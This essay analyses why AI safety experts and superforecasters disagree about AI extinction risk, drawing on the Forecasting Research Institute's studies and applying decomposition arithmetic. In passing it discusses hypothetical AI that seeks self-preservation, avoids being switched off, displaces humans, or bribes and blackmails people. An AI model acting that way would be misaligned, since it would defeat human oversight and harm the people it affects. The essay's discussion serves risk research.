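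Their answers tended to fall into two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool thought that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always turn them off if they behaved badly, and that catastrophic risks were overstated. They also tended to want AGI sooner. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected sufficiently advanced systems to seek self-preservation and control, and thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. The tournament's teams had argued over similar beliefs. Many respondents must have held beliefs from both clusters, however, since 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated.

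Field suggests that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research rather than from rejecting its premises. About 63% of respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is the idea that agents with very different aims will tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on, and it underlies the argument about AI protecting its reward. Among respondents familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising AI more capable than its supervisors, 15% agreed that people can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

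That is possible, but the evidence for it is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in whether respondents thought the risks overstated. The influence may also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers. Field had respondents read a short passage during the survey, and none of the passages, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell on the alignment problem, had a clear effect on their opinions. A few minutes of reading is a weak test, but the tournament's participants also barely changed their views after four months of debate.

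The survey also did not ask respondents to assume that AGI had arrived, so we cannot separate their views on danger from their views on capability. Average agreement that people can always turn AI off was 1.3 out of 5 among safety researchers and 2.9 among academics. The two groups also differed on whether existing methods can produce AGI (3.6 and 2.4) and on whether AGI is too far away to worry about (1.9 and 3.2). The sample included at most about ten safety researchers, so these averages are imprecise, but they suggest that the respondents who saw the most danger also expected powerful AI sooner.

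## The view that the dispute is about superhuman AI and its timing

"Powerful" AI can mean AI that does most cognitive work better than people can, or AI so far beyond people that it, rather than humanity, decides what happens in the world. Two forecasters might agree that the first kind will arrive this century but expect the second at very different dates. If only the second kind could end humanity, their disagreement about extinction risk would still come from different expectations about capability, but at a level well above AGI in Bostrom's sense.

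The tournament had no question on superintelligence, so Alexander guessed at the forecasters' views. He thought they would give AGI about an 80% chance of arriving by 2100 and split about 50–50 on whether superintelligence would follow. Giving superintelligence a 50% chance instead of treating it as certain would only halve a forecaster's estimate of the risk, which is far too little to explain an eightfold gap. FRI collected better evidence in a follow-up study in the spring of 2023.

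### Eleven skeptics and eleven concerned participants

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration on AI that the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran in April and May 2023. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change each side's views. FRI wanted to know, among other things, whether more time and better advocates would bring the two sides' views closer.

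The skeptic group consisted of nine superforecasters and two domain experts. In the tournament, all eleven had put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 below 1% and had stood out for the quality of their reasons. The concerned group consisted of eleven AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew AI well, and FRI expected them to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. To find them, FRI started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which also funded the study, and then searched more widely. Because FRI chose the groups for their disagreement, the gap between them does not show how much forecasters in general disagree.

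The project lasted eight weeks. The skeptics first read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this may be the most important century in history. Most discussion took place on an online forum, but every two weeks each participant also had a video call with a member of the other group, in which they tried to summarise each other's views. FRI staff moderated about 35 of these calls. Most skeptics also attended question sessions with AI risk experts from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and ARIA, a British government research agency. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. Participants spent much of this time looking for cruxes that would resolve by 2030.

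The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below one million, or yearly world output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years. The median skeptic's forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. The concerned group's forecast was 250 times the skeptics' at the start and about 170 times at the end. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six attributed this to the policy response to AI rather than to the skeptics' arguments. By the end, each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main obstacle to agreement.

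### Human-level AI by 2100, decisive power by 2045 or 2450

At a participant's suggestion, FRI also surveyed both groups on what AI would do over the next thousand years. Rosenberg and colleagues report these medians:

| Forecast | Skeptic group | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| AI exceeds human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Such AI exists by 2100, but people do not deploy it widely | 20.4% | 4% |
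| AI intentionally causes extinction by 2100 | 0.02% | 12% |
| AI causes extinction by 2100 without anyone intending it | 0.01% | 3% |
| People use AI to cause extinction by 2100 | 0.03% | 0.5% |
| Severe harm from AI before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| Severe harm from AI between 2100 and 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| Severe harm from AI between 2200 and 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Severe harm from AI at some point in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
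| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The first row suggests that expectations about capability explain none of the gap between the two groups' risk forecasts. Let C in the earlier formula be the arrival by 2100 of AI that beats people in over 95% of economically relevant domains. The skeptics gave C a probability of 90%, slightly higher than the concerned group's 88%. If weaker AI poses no existential risk, the skeptics' final forecast of 0.12% implies that such AI, if it arrived, would have about a 0.13% chance of causing an existential catastrophe (0.12% divided by 0.90). The same calculation gives 23% for the concerned group (20% divided by 0.88). On that assumption, the whole gap comes from disagreement about how dangerous such AI would be.

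The last row, however, supports this view. FRI asked for the year, if any, by which participants expected to agree that AI had "displaced humans as the primary force that determines what happens in the future" and had at least as much power relative to people as people had relative to other species in 2023. The two groups' medians are 405 years apart, and three of the skeptics answered "never". Suppose only AI this powerful could cause an existential catastrophe. The concerned group expects it early enough to cause one before 2100, but most of the skeptics don't.

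How much of the gap this could explain depends on the probability of displacement by 2100, which FRI did not ask for. For the concerned group it can hardly be above 88%, since AI would presumably have to beat people at most cognitive work first. If it is 88%, the group's forecast implies a 23% chance of catastrophe if displacement happens. Skeptics who saw the same danger in displacement would have to put its probability by 2100 at only about 0.5% to arrive at a 0.12% chance of catastrophe.

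A median date of 2450 does not require a figure that low. If the chance of displacement were the same every year from 2023, a median of 2450 would imply a probability by 2100 of

1 − 2^(−77/427) ≈ 12%.

The skeptics' estimate of the chance of catastrophe given displacement would then be about 1%, less than a twentieth of the concerned group's. Timing would account for a sevenfold difference between the groups, and disagreement about danger would account for the rest. But a constant yearly chance is an arbitrary assumption. Someone who expects AI to gain power gradually over centuries would put the chance of displacement before 2100 far below 12%, and timing would then explain much more of the difference.

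Comments from some of the skeptics support the larger role for timing. James (the report uses aliases for participants) said on a call that their view of the risk would be substantially different if the question were about the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century. Blake thought that people could probably build an AI capable of making extinction-level technology eventually, but probably not in the next 77 years. Gus thought it 15% likely that a superintelligence would seek human extinction, but at the start of the project put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.5%. An AI that seeks extinction may fail to achieve it, but 15% is far closer to the concerned group's figures than 0.5% is. Rosenberg and colleagues name two main sources of disagreement, only the first of which is about timing: how long it will take AI to far surpass people in every relevant domain, and how often AI would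 develop goals that might lead to extinction.

### Severe harm over a thousand years

Over the next thousand years, the two groups seem to expect similar harm at different times. The skeptics put the probability at 30% and the concerned group put it at 40%. The concerned group placed nearly all of its probability before 2100, while the skeptics placed most of theirs later. The Forecasting Research Institute cites these forecasts as part of its evidence that the two sides disagree less over longer periods.

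However, "severe harm" includes not only extinction but also the loss of half the world's population, or a fall in well-being that leaves people in the median country rating their lives below 4 out of 10. (The median country in 2020–2022 was Bolivia, at about 5.7.) FRI asked about each outcome separately for the period before 2100, and the groups thought different ones most likely. The skeptics' medians add up to 6.5% for very low well-being, 1% for the loss of half the population and about 0.06% for extinction. The concerned group's medians add up to 3%, 5% and 15.5%, respectively. The single harm that the skeptics thought most likely was people using AI to inflict misery, for example through a surveillance state.

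For later centuries, FRI asked only for the combined probability of all the outcomes. The skeptics' 30% might therefore consist mostly of dystopias, and the concerned group's 40% mostly of extinction. The two sides would then give similar totals but disagree about how likely AI is to cause extinction. The skeptics' total is also slightly unreliable, since their medians for the three periods add up to nearly 40%, not 30%.

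The skeptics' forecasts of severe harm also fit poorly with their date for displacement. They gave a 12% chance of severe harm in the 22nd century and 20% in the next eight centuries combined, or about 2.5% per century. If they thought AI became dangerous mainly by displacing people, their risk estimates should be highest from around 2450 onward. Instead they are highest before 2200, which suggests that they expect much of the harm to come from AI that people still control, or from AI that escapes control without taking over.

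### What would hold AI back for centuries

FRI gathered the skeptics' reasons for the long delay from their written rationales and three follow-up calls. Some thought that AI able to do more than 95% of cognitive tasks might still need people for a long tail of important ones. Physical skill, which an AI would need to gain control of resources, might also take longer to develop than cognitive skill (roboticists call this Moravec's paradox). Useful training data might also run out. Two skeptics said they would change their views on AI progress if AI could learn from sensory data much as people do. People also might not deploy powerful AI widely, because it costs too much or they decide against it.

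The concerned participants expected a much shorter delay. They thought AI that matched human researchers would work faster and more cheaply, and so would speed up its own improvement. One of them, Quentin, doubted that an AI would need robots, because it could bribe or blackmail people into acting for it and do many other things through computer systems.

Most of these arguments concern what AI will be able to do, so the 405 years must partly reflect different capability expectations. The exception is deployment, which depends on what people choose to do with AI. The skeptics' probability that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 without deploying it widely was about five times the concerned group's. But this difference alone is small. Subtracting that probability from each group's probability of powerful AI leaves about 70% for the skeptics and 84% for the concerned group.

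### Capability and power in "AI as Normal Technology"

Deployment is central to the best-known argument that AI could become very capable without becoming very powerful. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call AI "normal" in the way that electricity and the internet are normal. Such technologies can transform the world, but people don't think of them as a separate species. Narayanan and Kapoor intend this as a description of today's AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and advice on how to treat AI.

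Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's effects depend on its power, meaning its ability to modify its environment, rather than on its intelligence, which they consider poorly defined, especially across species. According to *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, a commentary on their essay, people who expect superintelligence concentrate on keeping control of AI because they think a more capable AI will more or less inevitably be more powerful. Narayanan and Kapoor do not assume this. They think safety depends mainly on institutions, incentives and regulation, which affect how much power an AI gets.

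Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence is that people adopt AI slowly where mistakes can do serious harm. They compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. One tool for detecting sepsis seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Self-driving cars improved by driving, collecting data and driving again, much as the game-playing program AlphaZero improved by playing against itself. The cars took more than two decades, compared with a few hours for AlphaZero, because developers had to expand each round of driving slowly to keep it safe. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar limits wherever AI has to learn from experiments on people or organisations.

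*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* is a reply by the AI Futures Project, whose forecasters expect AI to start improving itself within two to ten years and to become superintelligent as a result. They accept that nobody can say whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein, but they argue that Mozart was plainly smarter than a tree shrew, and that nobody could predict what Mozart or the shrew would do without knowing this. They also see no reason why AI should always need far more practice than a teenager, who learns to drive in a few months.

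The AI Futures Project thinks the boldest users, rather than the most cautious, set the pace of adoption. Hospitals may be slow to buy a sepsis tool, but 76% of doctors in one study already used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions. AI companies can use their own models immediately, with little regulation to stop them. If this produced superintelligence, the superintelligence could help remove other obstacles, for example by persuading bureaucracies to cut red tape. The project concedes that industry would adopt AI more slowly where it needs robots and rebuilt factories.

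The figures on adoption are better evidence of how much people use AI than of how much power it has. A doctor who asks ChatGPT to check a treatment plan still decides on the treatment. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The argument about AI companies is more serious because it doesn't depend on how quickly everyone else adopts AI. It does depend on self-improvement leading to superintelligence, which the AI Futures Project calls the key point of disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's role in AI research to grow gradually. The two sides therefore disagree about how capable AI will become and about whether that capability will give it power. Narayanan and Kapoor don't give probabilities, so we can't tell which disagreement matters more.

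People who call AI a "normal technology" may expect it to be more capable than the word "normal" implies. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, interprets Narayanan as expecting AI to automate many kinds of work, including most of a chief executive's decisions. If so, someone with his views could answer the question about AI that beats people at most cognitive work much as the concerned group did, and still answer "never" to the question on displacement.

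### Whether displacement is already a loss of control

This possibility raises a problem for the view that the gap is about timing. An AI that could outdo all of humanity but did only what people told it to do would not have displaced them. Skeptics could therefore give a date of 2450 either because they doubt that AI will become so capable before then or because they expect people to keep control of it. If the second reason explains the date, it reflects their view of how dangerous a capable AI would be and is not evidence that they expect AI to become capable later.

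The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) did not separate these reasons. In its list of open questions, it asks why the skeptics expect such a long delay between powerful AI and displacement, then rephrases this as asking when they expect superintelligence. The two questions are equivalent only if superintelligence would certainly take control, which Narayanan and Kapoor dispute.

Some participants did not think displacement by AI would necessarily be bad. One skeptic wrote that a vastly superintelligent AI would of course take power, and the skeptic would usually be upset if it did not, because they expected it to have learned human values. This person's date for displacement is therefore almost purely a forecast of AI capability, and their low estimate of risk comes from trusting the AI's values. One concerned participant gave a 10% probability to an AI takeover that would not lead to extinction.

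The groups' forecasts of economic growth help separate capability from control. FRI repeated the tournament's question on 15% growth, this time for 2070. The median was 2% for the skeptics and 43% for the concerned group, and every skeptic's forecast was below every concerned participant's. The question excluded anything produced by AI outside human control. Stella, a concerned participant, thought such growth would be a sign that people had learned to control very capable AI, and put the chance of catastrophe at 1% if it happened and about 20% if it did not. Vincent, also in the concerned group, thought economically useful AI and dangerous AI would have a lot in common, and put the same chances at 60% and 14%. Of the 22 participants, ten thought such growth would mean higher risk, eight thought it would mean lower risk, and four saw no difference.

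The concerned group's forecast for growth under human control was about twenty times the skeptics'. If the groups disagreed only about whether people would keep control, it should have been lower than the skeptics'. The concerned group expected more from AI whether or not people remained in charge, so at least part of the 405 years probably reflects a difference in how capable the groups expect AI to become beyond the level on which they agree. But because growth also depends on adoption, these forecasts can't show whether the concerned group expects more capable AI or expects the world to put the same AI to use sooner.

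## The view that broader outlooks drive both judgments

The skeptics in FRI's adversarial collaboration thought AI would take centuries longer to displace humans than the concerned group did, and they also thought it less likely to develop dangerous goals. Both judgments may have a common cause. Someone who expects the world to change slowly and distrusts long arguments about the future might therefore expect AI to be both less capable and less dangerous. If so, splitting the disagreement into a part about capability and a part about danger would measure two effects of that outlook without identifying it as their cause.

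### Different starting points

Rosenberg and colleagues noticed that many of the participants' disagreements extended beyond AI to what kinds of evidence to trust and which past events to compare with the arrival of advanced AI. The skeptics tended to start from how slowly the world has usually changed. New technologies take a long time to develop and spread, and old ones last longer than people predict, so they thought humanity was unlikely to go extinct rapidly. The concerned group tended to focus on what more intelligent species have done to others. Large mammals died out on most continents after humans arrived, and the group thought humanity's prospects would be just as poor once AI was much more capable than people.

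Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. It could be the claim that AI will kill everybody, after humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years, or the claim that humanity will keep surviving alongside something smarter than itself.

Evidence can sometimes change these starting points. One concerned participant lowered their forecast during the project after learning more about how often other species had gone extinct since humans arose.

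### Chains of events

Teshi, a concerned participant, thought that skeptics multiplied the probabilities of the events that must all happen for humanity to go extinct, while concerned forecasters did the same for the events that must all happen for humanity to survive.

Suppose that each list has four events and that each event has a 50% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The skeptic's calculation gives a probability of extinction of

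0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 6%.

The concerned forecaster's calculation gives the same 6%, but as the probability of survival, so the risk of extinction is 94%. The skeptic lists events that must all happen for humanity to go extinct, while the concerned forecaster lists events that must all happen for it to survive. The skeptic's estimate of the risk is too low if there are routes to extinction not on the list, and the concerned forecaster's is too high if there are other ways to survive.

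Three skeptics said their main disagreement with the other group was about the long chain of events needed for extinction. Some of those events concern AI's future abilities and others concern how it would use them, so a habit of looking for the event that might not happen can lower both P(C) and P(E | C).

The skeptics also doubted that theoretical arguments were much use for forecasting. Gus had spent enough time on thought experiments at college to be very wary of them, and Blake thought that reality usually overwhelms theory. But they said a demonstration would shift their views. The median skeptic gave a 1% chance that evaluators would conclude by 2030 that AI could replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. If evaluators did conclude this, the median skeptic would put the risk of existential catastrophe at 1%, rather than 0.1% if they did not.

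The groups also differed on whose opinions counted as evidence. FRI scored each question by how much participants could expect its answer to change their forecasts, as a percentage of the change they could expect from learning whether AI would cause a catastrophe. The most informative question for the skeptics was whether superforecasters would become worried about AI, which scored 1.15% for them and 0.43% for the concerned group. Another question, whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates of the risk by 2030, scored 2.43% for the concerned group and zero for the median skeptic. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that participants assumed people whose reasoning they trusted would change their minds only in response to good evidence, but did not assume the same about the other side. They consider this more likely than that participants meant to defer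 to their peers.

### Arguing against precedent

The concerned group's arguments may be long because of the position it is defending more than the way its members tend to think. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that nobody has ever developed AGI, built a technology that could kill everyone, or automated supply chains enough for them to run without people. A skeptic can cite this record, while anyone who expects a break with it has to explain why the future will be different, which takes more steps.

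Another commenter agreed that this was probably the explanation, but did not think it helped the concerned side. The commenter argued that long, complex arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that when one fails to persuade careful people with good forecasting records, that is a sign that it is weak. The commenter also suspected that people who work on AI safety are biased, since they would be among the most important people in history if they were right, while a superforecaster would lose little by raising an estimate to 2% or 3%.

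Others replied that the superforecasters had earned their records on geopolitical questions that resolved within months, and that several members of the concerned group had records at least as good. FRI had also picked these skeptics for their low forecasts, so their failure to be persuaded is weaker evidence than the same failure would be in a random sample. But the superforecasters in the original tournament had not been picked for their views on AI, and months of argument barely moved them either.

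The point about precedent seems right to me as far as it goes, and it means we can't infer from people's arguments about AI that they prefer theory in general.

A third commenter made the related objection that calling the difference a "worldview" is premature until we know whether the concerned group trusts such arguments on other subjects, since it might only be special pleading for an idea they are attached to. Rosenberg and colleagues list this among their open questions.

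### Worry about other risks

The tournament's forecasts on other subjects offer some evidence for this view. The Forecasting Research Institute found that participants who gave higher estimates of AI risk also tended to give higher estimates for biological risks and the use of nuclear weapons. Expectations about AI can't easily explain why someone would worry more about nuclear war. The best reciprocal scorers also gave lower forecasts on other subjects as well as on AI.

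Experts and superforecasters also disagreed about pandemics. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, uses the tournament's forecasts to ask whether the benefits of faster science outweigh the danger of new bioweapons. These are the median forecasts that a pathogen will kill more than 1% of humanity within five years:

| Pathogen | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
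|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetically engineered | Superforecasters | 0.25% | 1.5% | 4% |
| Genetically engineered | Domain experts | 1.22% | 8% | 10.25% |
| Not genetically engineered | Superforecasters | 0.5% | 1.69% | 3.62% |
| Not genetically engineered | Domain experts | 1% | 5% | 8.14% |

Clancy also used the forecasts to estimate the yearly danger from advanced biotechnology. The experts' forecasts implied a yearly death rate 20 times as high as the superforecasters' did, and a yearly extinction risk 140 times as high. These ratios are not directly comparable with the eightfold gap on AI, which concerns the total risk by 2100, but they show that large gaps also occur outside AI. Because AI might help people make engineered pathogens, the forecasts for other pathogens are a cleaner comparison. The experts' figure for those by 2100 is still more than twice the superforecasters'.

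However, the domain experts in this table are specialists in biological risk, and a different group gave the 3% for AI. The table may only show that people who study a danger worry about it more than generalists do, perhaps because worried people choose to study it. The correlation across risks is better evidence for a general outlook, because it compares the same person's answers on different subjects.

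General worry probably does not explain the whole gap between experts and superforecasters on AI. Among long-run threats, Karger and colleagues found specialists especially pessimistic about AI. For 2100, the experts' forecast was 2.2 times the superforecasters' for non-engineered pathogens and 5.6 times for an AI catastrophe. If the first ratio measured general pessimism, a factor of about 2.5 would be specific to AI. This is only a rough guide, since different experts answered the two questions and the AI question required ten times as many deaths.

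### What a shared cause does to the division

Suppose Ada still gives powerful AI an 80% chance and puts the risk of extinction at 5% if it arrives, for an overall risk of 4%. Ben now says 25% and 1.6%, for 0.4% overall. Each of his figures is about a third of hers, so arithmetically, half of their disagreement is about capability and half is about danger. But if both of Ben's figures are low because he discounts all predictions of dramatic change, the two halves have one cause. If powerful AI then arrived, he might come to distrust that habit and raise his estimate of the danger well above 1.6%.

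A perfectly consistent forecaster would already have allowed for this, because P(E | C) is meant to reflect everything they would learn from the arrival of powerful AI. But people do not always foresee how they will react to events. The concerned participants often expected particular AI policies to change their forecasts little, yet a few lowered their forecasts substantially during the project because policymakers had started paying attention to AI risk.

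The same problem arises when researchers try to explain why forecasts vary across a whole group. If weaker AI poses no risk, P(E) is the product of P(C) and P(E | C), and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The variance, a measure of how spread out the forecasts are, then has three parts:

Var(log P(E)) = Var(log P(C)) + Var(log P(E | C)) + 2 Cov(log P(C), log P(E | C)).

The last part is the covariance, which is positive if people who think powerful AI is more likely also tend to think it is more dangerous. It can't be assigned to capability or danger alone. If the first two parts are equal and the correlation between the two judgments is 0.5, the covariance part makes up a third of the total. If the judgments are uncorrelated, it is zero, and the total can be divided between capability and danger.

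We can't infer the size of this term from the tournament's correlation between AI, biological and nuclear risk, because the term depends on two judgments about AI. Other evidence is mixed. If the skeptics expected slow change, they should have doubted that AI would beat people at most cognitive work by 2100, but they thought this as likely as the concerned group did. The five Samotsvety members without a background in effective altruism thought AGI was a little more likely than their colleagues did, but less dangerous. On the other hand, the skeptics forecast low economic growth and a late date for displacement, as people who think the world changes slowly would. Their outlook seems to have affected their forecasts of AI's effects on the world more than their forecasts of its abilities.

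### Recruitment, earlier estimates and question format

The way people enter a study can also make their worries correlate. Far more of the tournament's experts than its superforecasters had ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members discuss pandemics and nuclear war as well as AI. Members might worry about all three because they have heard the arguments, or they might have joined because they were already worried. In either case, different social circles could produce much of the pattern without any deeper difference in how people think about change.

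Recruitment is an even bigger problem for the findings on worldview. FRI recruited many of the concerned participants through the effective altruism community, so any habit of thought common there would differ between the groups, whether or not it influenced their forecasts.

Earlier estimates may have influenced the tournament's participants too. The background material on AI listed seven: four of 5%, one of 10%, one of 0.05% and one range from 0 to 10%. The domain experts' median of 3% is not far from 5%, which would fit with anchoring, the tendency to give a number close to one just seen. The superforecasters saw the same list and gave 0.38%, so anchoring can explain the gap only if the experts gave the list more weight, perhaps because they trusted its sources more. Anchoring may even have narrowed the gap. One participant, who put the risk at 22%, suspected that others did not want to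 go above 10% because they saw it as the most pessimistic respectable answer.

The format of a question can change answers by far more than the eightfold gap between the experts and superforecasters. In FRI's survey of the public, people who answered in odds gave risks about six orders of magnitude lower, though they had also seen examples of very unlikely events, which may have acted as anchors. However, the experts and superforecasters answered in the same format, so the format could create a gap between them only if it affected the two groups differently.

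That could happen if superforecasters are more comfortable with very small numbers. Somebody who rarely uses probabilities below 1% may write 1% for any remote danger, where a superforecaster would write 0.01%. That person would look more worried about every risk, and the ratio between the groups' forecasts would be largest where the probabilities are smallest. The tournament's forecasts of AI extinction fit this pattern, since the ratio is far larger for 2030 than for 2100. But the same pattern would appear if the experts expected dangerous AI much sooner.

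### How to test the view

If "worldview" means whatever still divides people after months of argument, no result could count against this explanation. Rosenberg and colleagues come close to using the word this way when they treat the lack of agreement as evidence that the dispute extends beyond facts about AI. They acknowledge that reading and discussion gave participants little new evidence about the future of AI. People who disagreed only about such facts might therefore have kept their views too.

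Personality would be easier to measure than a broader outlook. The skeptics spent more time on each question, met more deadlines and answered more emails, so FRI thought they might be more conscientious, though they may just have had more free time. Early reviewers of the report guessed that the concerned group might be more open to experience. Neither idea has much support yet.

Forecasting accuracy so far also doesn't show that either outlook is better. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, superforecasters and domain experts did about equally well overall on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The questions covered several risks, so if either group's general outlook had badly misled it about the near future, its scores should have been lower.

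A better test would be to ask the same forecasters about large but harmless changes unrelated to AI, such as a permanent settlement on Mars. If the two sides differ in how fast they expect the world to change, the concerned group should give higher probabilities for these changes too. If they differ only in how much they worry, they should disagree about disasters but not about Mars. If they disagreed only about AI, broader outlooks would not explain the disagreement, and the cause would have to be their beliefs about AI itself.

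## How to calculate each part's share of the gap

Even if one outlook lies behind both judgments, it is possible to calculate how much each contributes to the gap. The calculation needs three forecasts from the same people: the overall risk of extinction, the probability that powerful AI arrives, and the probability of extinction if it does. FRI asked for the last of these only in the closing survey, where participants had to assume that AGI, or transformative AI, had arrived by 2070. Hadshar reports these medians:

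| Forecast | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-caused extinction by 2100 | 0.225% | 2% | 8.9 |
| AGI by 2070 | 13% | 20% | 1.5 |
| Extinction by 2100, assuming AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| Extinction by 2200, assuming AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |
| Transformative AI by 2070 | 3.75% | 15% | 4 |
| Extinction by 2100, assuming transformative AI by 2070 | 1% | 3% | 3 |
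| Extinction by 2200, assuming transformative AI by 2070 | 3% | 5% | 1.7 |

The survey's respondents included 78 superforecasters and 23 domain experts. The first row comes from the tournament and covers only people who also took the survey (21 of them domain experts), so its figures differ from the 0.38% and 3% given earlier. The rough definitions are the same as before: AGI is cheap AI that can replace human labour, and transformative AI is marked by a year of 15% growth.

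The domain experts' risk estimate is 8.9 times the superforecasters', and the difference is 2% − 0.225% = 1.775 percentage points. One can divide either the ratio or the difference into a part for capability expectations and a part for danger given capability.

### Comparing ratios

The simplest method assumes that AI poses no risk unless it reaches the stated level by 2070, so that P(E) = P(C) × P(E | C). The ratio between the two groups' risks is then the ratio of their capability expectations times the ratio of their estimates of danger. For AGI, this gives

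(20% / 13%) × (6% / 1%) = 1.54 × 6 = 9.2,

which is close to the actual ratio of 8.9.

To find what share of a ninefold ratio comes from a factor of 1.54, one can again take logarithms. With natural logarithms (any other base gives the same shares),

log 1.54 + log 6 = 0.431 + 1.792 = 2.223.

Capability's share is 0.431 / 2.223 = 19%, and danger's share is the remaining 81%.

For transformative AI, the ratios are

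(15% / 3.75%) × (3% / 1%) = 4 × 3 = 12,

and the logarithms are

log 4 + log 3 = 1.386 + 1.099 = 2.485.

Capability's share is now 1.386 / 2.485 = 56%.

This second figure, 56%, is close to McCluskey's "something like half" but doesn't confirm it, because it applies only to futures with transformative AI by 2070, and both groups saw most of the risk in other futures. Multiplying the superforecasters' two forecasts for transformative AI gives 3.75% × 1% = 0.0375%, a sixth of their overall risk of 0.225%. The domain experts' product is 15% × 3% = 0.45%, less than a quarter of their 2%. The products for AGI, 0.13% and 1.2%, cover about 60% of each group's risk, so the assumption behind the method is closer to true for AGI.

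### Swapping one group's expectations into the other's forecast

Demographers have a method that includes the rest of the risk. One town may have a higher death rate than another because a larger share of its people are old, or because people of the same age die at a higher rate there. In 1955 Evelyn Kitagawa showed how to separate these causes by calculating what one town's death rate would be if it had the other town's mix of ages. The economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder later used the same idea to study wage differences. Here, the probability of AGI corresponds to the share of old people, and the risks of extinction with and without AGI correspond to the death rates of old and young people.

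The survey did not ask about the risk without AGI by 2070, but rearranging the formula gives it:

P(E | not C) = (P(E) − P(C) × P(E | C)) / P(not C).

For the superforecasters, this is

(0.225% − 0.13 × 1%) / 0.87 = 0.095% / 0.87 = 0.109%,

and for the domain experts it is

(2% − 0.20 × 6%) / 0.80 = 0.8% / 0.80 = 1%.

Now give the superforecasters the domain experts' 20% chance of AGI and leave their views on danger alone. Their risk becomes

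0.20 × 1% + 0.80 × 0.109% = 0.287%.

It was 0.225%, so the swap raises it by 0.062 points and closes 0.062 / 1.775 = 3.5% of the gap. In the other direction, give the domain experts the superforecasters' 13%. Their risk becomes

0.13 × 6% + 0.87 × 1% = 1.65%.

That is a fall of 0.35 points, or 0.35 / 1.775 = 19.7% of the gap. There is no reason to prefer either direction, so the usual practice is to average the two results, which gives (3.5% + 19.7%) / 2 = 11.6%, or about 12%.

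The steps for transformative AI are the same. Without it, the superforecasters' risk is

(0.225% − 0.0375 × 1%) / 0.9625 = 0.1875% / 0.9625 = 0.195%,

and the domain experts' risk is

(2% − 0.15 × 3%) / 0.85 = 1.55% / 0.85 = 1.824%.

With the domain experts' expectations, the superforecasters' risk would be

0.15 × 1% + 0.85 × 0.195% = 0.316%,

a rise of 0.091 points, or 5.1% of the gap. With the superforecasters' expectations, the domain experts' risk would be

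0.0375 × 3% + 0.9625 × 1.824% = 1.868%,

a fall of 0.132 points, or 7.5% of the gap. The average is about 6%.

The rest of the gap comes from disagreement about the danger if AI reaches the stated level by 2070 and disagreement about the risk if it does not. The first part equals the difference between the groups' estimates of danger, multiplied by the average of their probabilities that AI reaches the level. For AGI, that is (6% − 1%) × 0.165 = 0.825 points. The second part, calculated the same way for futures without AGI, is (1% − 0.109%) × 0.835 = 0.744 points.

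| Source of the gap | With AGI | With transformative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Whether AI reaches the level by 2070 | 0.21 points (12%) | 0.11 points (6%) |
| Danger if it does | 0.83 points (46%) | 0.19 points (11%) |
| Risk if it does not | 0.74 points (42%) | 1.48 points (83%) |

### Why one survey gives answers from 6% to 56%

One method compares ratios and ignores the risk outside the named capability, while the other compares percentage points and includes that risk. Making these two choices separately gives four ways to calculate capability's share. The two new calculations average both directions of swapping when the direction changes the result.

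| Calculation | With AGI | With transformative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ratios, ignoring other risk | 19% | 56% |
| Percentage points, ignoring other risk | 23% | 55% |
| Ratios, keeping other risk | 10% | 9% |
| Percentage points, keeping other risk | 12% | 6% |

Using ratios instead of percentage points changes the result by no more than four percentage points. Including the other risk in the calculation matters far more, especially for transformative AI, where it cuts capability's share from over half to under a tenth. The definition of powerful AI also matters a lot, but only if the other risk is ignored. The groups roughly agreed on when AI would be able to replace human labour, but their estimates of the danger differed by a factor of six. On transformative AI, they disagreed somewhat more about whether it would come than about how dangerous it would be.

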